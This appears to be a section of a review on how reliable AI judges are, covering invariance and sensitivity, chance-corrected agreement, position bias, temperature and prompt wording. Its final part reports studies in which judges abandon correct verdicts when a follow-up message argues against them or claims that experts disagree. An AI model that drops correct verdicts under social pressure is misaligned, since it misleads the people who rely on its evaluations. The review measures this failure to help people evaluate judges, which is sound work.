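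None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases was significant, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the releases were equally good, because LLMBar has only 419 pairs and a real gain of two points could easily go undetected. The comparisons also cover only one model family, and Zhang and Yang's results for Qwen and Gemma show that an upgrade can make a judge much better at separating good work from bad.

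Even equal accuracy would not mean that two versions give the same verdicts, because new errors can offset corrections, as they did in reWordBench.

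## Is a stable judge an accurate one?

A judge can give the same verdicts every time and still be wrong. An extreme case is a judge that gives every response 7 out of 10. Its scores never change, no pair of candidates switches order, and for any given pass mark, each response gets the same result every time. But the judge is useless because it can't tell a good response from a bad one.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

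Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply the idea of construct validity to AI judges. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. For a judge, this means that its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect that quality and change after an edit that does. They measure this with two rates:

- Invariance, the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
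- Sensitivity, the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

A judge that always gives a 7 has 100% invariance and 0% sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has 0% invariance and 100% sensitivity. Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of the two rates is possible, so even a judge with perfect invariance may have no sensitivity. High sensitivity also means little unless invariance is reported with it. Averaging the two rates doesn't help, because both of these useless judges would get 50%.

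Their last proposition concerns the cut that turns scores into verdicts. Suppose a judge gives ten answers one 6, three 7s, four 8s and two 9s. An irrelevant edit lowers any score by 1 point, and a relevant edit, such as a planted factual error, lowers it by 3. Both rates then depend on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 40% |
| 6 | 90% | 80% |
| 7 | 70% | 90% |

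All three rows describe the same judge, but its results at marks of 5 and 7 look like those of two very different judges. A poor judge with a high default mark can appear more sensitive than a better judge with a low one. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each judge for a graded score, apply the mark themselves, and compare judges at marks where invariance is at least 90%.

They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Three people checked that these edits really did make the sentence claim more. The irrelevant edits changed the format, the tone or the order of clauses. Here are four of the judges and the average of all seven:

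| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity to broader claims | Sensitivity to more confident claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 63% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 47% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 10% | 9% |
| Average of seven | 95% | 38% | 26% |

Average sensitivity across both kinds of relevant edit was 32%. The judges did worst on edits that removed a hedge such as "may", which changed only 21% of verdicts.

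The true invariance is probably lower than the measured one, because Chen and colleagues left out two kinds of edit that lengthen a claim. The annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits were irrelevant, but length is a well-known source of bias. The measured sensitivity may be somewhat too low, because a judge can lower its score without crossing the cutoff. All seven judges are fairly small or cheap models. Chen and colleagues also say in the abstract that asking for accuracy has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but the experiment behind that claim has not taken place.

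*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) included both kinds of test. One of them inverts the meaning of a response and checks whether the judge's decision flips. It came out a few months before the paper by Chen and colleagues, who believe they were the first to measure sensitivity in judges.

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, ran similar tests on three judges. The table compares two of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the older and very small Gemma 3 4B, on scores for conversations (MT-Bench), comparisons of answers to web searches (Search Arena), and pass/fail grading of school mathematics (GSM8K):

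| Test | Judge | Accuracy | Changed on a rerun | Changed after an irrelevant edit | Worsened responses detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek | 59% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 69% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma | 50% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53% |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek | 66% | 2.6% | 8.1% | – |
| Search Arena | Gemma | 53% | 0.4% | 13.8% | – |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek | 98% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 68% |
| GSM8K | Gemma | 91% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9% |

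On MT-Bench, Gemma was more stable but less accurate than the other judge. On Search Arena, Gemma almost never changed its verdict on a rerun but changed 14% of its verdicts after harmless edits, so a rerun test alone would have greatly overstated its stability.

Some of DeepSeek's detections on MT-Bench are probably due to chance. Hassell and colleagues ignored changes of up to one point when they counted flips, but they counted any drop in score as a detection. A judge with noisier scores will produce more of these drops by chance.

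A judge can also become more stable by calling more ties, as in Yorke's experiments on Arena-Hard. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on two identical copies of an answer, for which the only sensible verdict is a tie. Two Qwen models called a tie on all 102 tasks, under both a neutral prompt and a stricter one. But when one answer was better than the other, the stricter prompt reduced the older model's correct choices from 82% to 59%.

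An exploratory test with the same model suggests why. With the stricter prompt, the model stopped favoring one of two different answers of equal quality, which it had done in 26% of calls. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, correct choices fell from 94% to 50% because the model declared ties instead.

### Agreement beyond chance

On mathematics, Gemma was 91% accurate but detected only 9% of worsened answers. This could happen if most of the original answers were right and Gemma approved nearly everything. Raw agreement with the correct labels can't rule that out.

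Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the labels would match if the judge passed the same number of answers but picked them at random. Suppose people pass 80 out of 100 answers, and three judges grade the same answers:

| Answers the judge passes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
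|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90 | 82% | 74% | 0.31 |
| 80 | 92% | 68% | 0.75 |

The judge that passes every answer agrees with people 80% of the time and has a κ of 0. The next judge agrees with people only slightly more often, 82% of the time, but it has some ability to tell good answers from bad.

Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges and found that raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 79% to 85%, while κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than κ. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can't explain most of this gap. If the three verdicts (first, second or tie) are equally common, chance agreement is a third, and raw agreement of 85% gives a κ of 0.78, whereas they report about 0.48.

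Ties are a more likely explanation. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but κ apparently includes them, so a judge that disagrees with people about ties scores much lower on κ. On RewardBench, where every pair has a better response, the average gap between the two figures was only 10 points, close to what would be expected from chance correction.

The choice of labels matters at least as much as the formula. On JudgeBench, where the labels show which answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 for the same 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench.

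Norman and colleagues also found judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992 out of 1, yet when it was given every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 63% of the time.

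Most of the judges were not both repeatable and biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a repeatability of 0.977, little position bias and the highest κ on MT-Bench. Repeatability neither causes nor prevents bias.

A judge that picks each position about 50% of the time can still be affected by order, because the effects can cancel out across pairs. MiniMax M2.7 favoured one position only 52% of the time, yet reversing the order changed its verdict on 18% of pairs, close to the 19% for Qwen 3 8B. Some of MiniMax's changes were probably random variation between runs, since it was also one of the least repeatable judges.

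Agreement between judges is no better as evidence of accuracy. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three AI judges and three people rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The judges may share a bias, though the low correlations are partly due to the human ratings. When people agree so little, their average is noisy, and even an excellent judge would struggle to match it.

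Trustworthy labels can also show where a judge makes errors. In Zhu's study of checklist grading, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Rerunning the judge, however many times, would not have shown that those were the lines to rewrite.

### Random variation or sensitivity to wording?

When an operator rewords a prompt and the verdict changes, the cause may be the new wording or just random variation between calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two judges that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses at random on every call, while the other always chooses A under half of the prompts and always B under the rest.

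| | Coin-toss judge | Wording-dependent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that choose A | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two calls with the same prompt disagree | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that two calls with randomly drawn prompts disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Disagreement due to wording | 0% | 50% |

The last row is the difference between the two rows above it. Repeating calls and taking a majority vote would help with the coin-toss judge's randomness, although it can't create a preference that the judge lacks. It would not help with the wording-dependent judge, which needs votes from several differently worded prompts.

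For pairwise comparison, the order of the answers matters too. Feng, Meng and colleagues run every prompt in both orders and divide the total disagreement into four parts:

total disagreement = wording + order + interaction + rerun variation

The total is the chance that two calls disagree when each call uses a randomly drawn prompt and order. The interaction is how much the effect of order depends on the wording.

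With few calls, rerun variation can look like an effect of wording. If the coin-toss judge is called twice on each prompt, it will choose A both times on about a quarter of prompts and B both times on another quarter. A researcher who ignored rerun variation would conclude that some prompts favour A and others B. With many prompts, the estimated wording part would be about 0.25 instead of 0.

The correction is to measure agreement only between different calls. For the coin-toss judge, two calls give the same verdict half the time, whether their prompts are the same or different, so the estimated effect of wording averages 0. This requires at least two calls for each combination of prompt and order, because a single call can only be compared with itself.

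The correction can change which judge looks better. In one comparison, the uncorrected wording part was 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. After correction, it was 0.005 for Qwen and 0.018 for Gemma, so Gemma was more sensitive to wording.

### What a lower temperature does

Operators often set the temperature to zero to make a judge more consistent. Feng, Meng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with 40 pairs of answers, 48 prompts of the same meaning, both orders, and four calls for each combination:

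| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun variation | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Wording, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Rerun variation almost disappeared, while the effect of wording rose nearly fivefold. The uncorrected estimate showed none of this rise because the fall in rerun variation happened to cancel it out.

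Suppose a judge chooses A 70% of the time under one prompt and B 70% of the time under another. At temperature zero, the judge always gives the more likely verdict, so the two prompts produce opposite verdicts every time. The wording now determines the verdict completely, even though the judge's underlying probabilities haven't changed.

The wording part rose by only 0.043, though, while rerun variation fell by 0.348. Two calls with different prompts agreed 71% of the time at temperature zero, up from 57%, so the judge became steadier overall. But reruns now reveal almost none of the remaining instability. Feng, Meng and colleagues confirmed the increase on new pairs and new prompts, and found a smaller one in Gemma 4.

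They also measured whether a lower temperature made Qwen's final decisions more accurate. Each decision combined four votes, one from each of two prompts with the answers in each order. At temperature zero, the share of two-two ties rose from 19% to 39%. In nearly all of these ties, across several sets of pairs, Qwen chose whichever answer came first, so reversing the order reversed its vote.

The effect on accuracy therefore depended on how the researchers treated ties. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when they counted a tie as no decision and rose by 8.0 points when they settled it by coin toss. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result is conclusive on its own. When they later pooled 240 pairs and settled ties by coin toss, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 4.7.

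Wrong decisions fell by 12.8 points when ties counted as no decision, because many of them turned into ties. This helps if a person can review the ties with little effort, but not if leaving a pair undecided is almost as bad as choosing the wrong answer.

### Can someone talk a judge out of its verdict?

A judge that gives the same verdict on every rerun may still change it when someone argues against it. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two old models, on 100 pairs of answers. Only 1% of verdicts changed on a rerun, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. When a follow-up message argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed. When the message said that experts disagreed with the judge, 74% reversed.

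The message in this test always named the answer the judge had rejected, so every reversal was also a move towards the challenger's choice. The test therefore can't distinguish a judge that adopts whatever answer the challenger names from one that reverses its verdict after any challenge. Dutta and Moharir ran another test in which the named answer didn't depend on the judge's verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but their final choice matched the named answer only 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. The challenges made the judges change verdicts without steering them towards a particular answer.

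These figures imply that, oddly, the judges reversed slightly more of their verdicts when the challenge supported them (about 21%) than when it opposed them (about 18%). The 18% is also hard to reconcile with the 49% in the earlier test, where the challenge opposed the verdict too. The messages may have differed between the tests, and 49% is probably not a typical rate.

Reversing a verdict helps if the verdict was wrong. In the first test, the judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that conflicted with human preferences, but also 45% of those that matched them. Because most of the original verdicts matched, 64% of the reversals made the result worse. Appeals to experts reduced the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48% in that test, but only from 64% to 61% in the other.

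Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that the format of a challenge affects how often models accept it. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a conflicting answer with its full reasoning. The models adopted the conflicting answer 56% of the time on average when it came as a user's follow-up, compared with 44% when they saw both answers side by side and had to choose. GPT-4o-mini, one of Dutta and Moharir's judges, was the only model that adopted it more often in the side-by-side format.

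To measure whether the changes were improvements, Kim and Khashabi subtracted the share of right answers that the models abandoned from the share of wrong answers that they corrected:

| Challenge | Adopted the conflicting answer | Wrong answers corrected minus right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison | 44% | 25 points |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56% | 21 points |
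| Casual follow-up that only asserts the other answer | 85% | 17 points |
| Formal follow-up that gives the other answer without reasoning | 24% | 15 points |

The side-by-side comparison was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the most persuasive challenge was among the worst. An operator who doubts a verdict should therefore put the objection into a new side-by-side comparison instead of arguing with the judge. However, the advantage over a well-reasoned follow-up is small, and newer models may respond differently.
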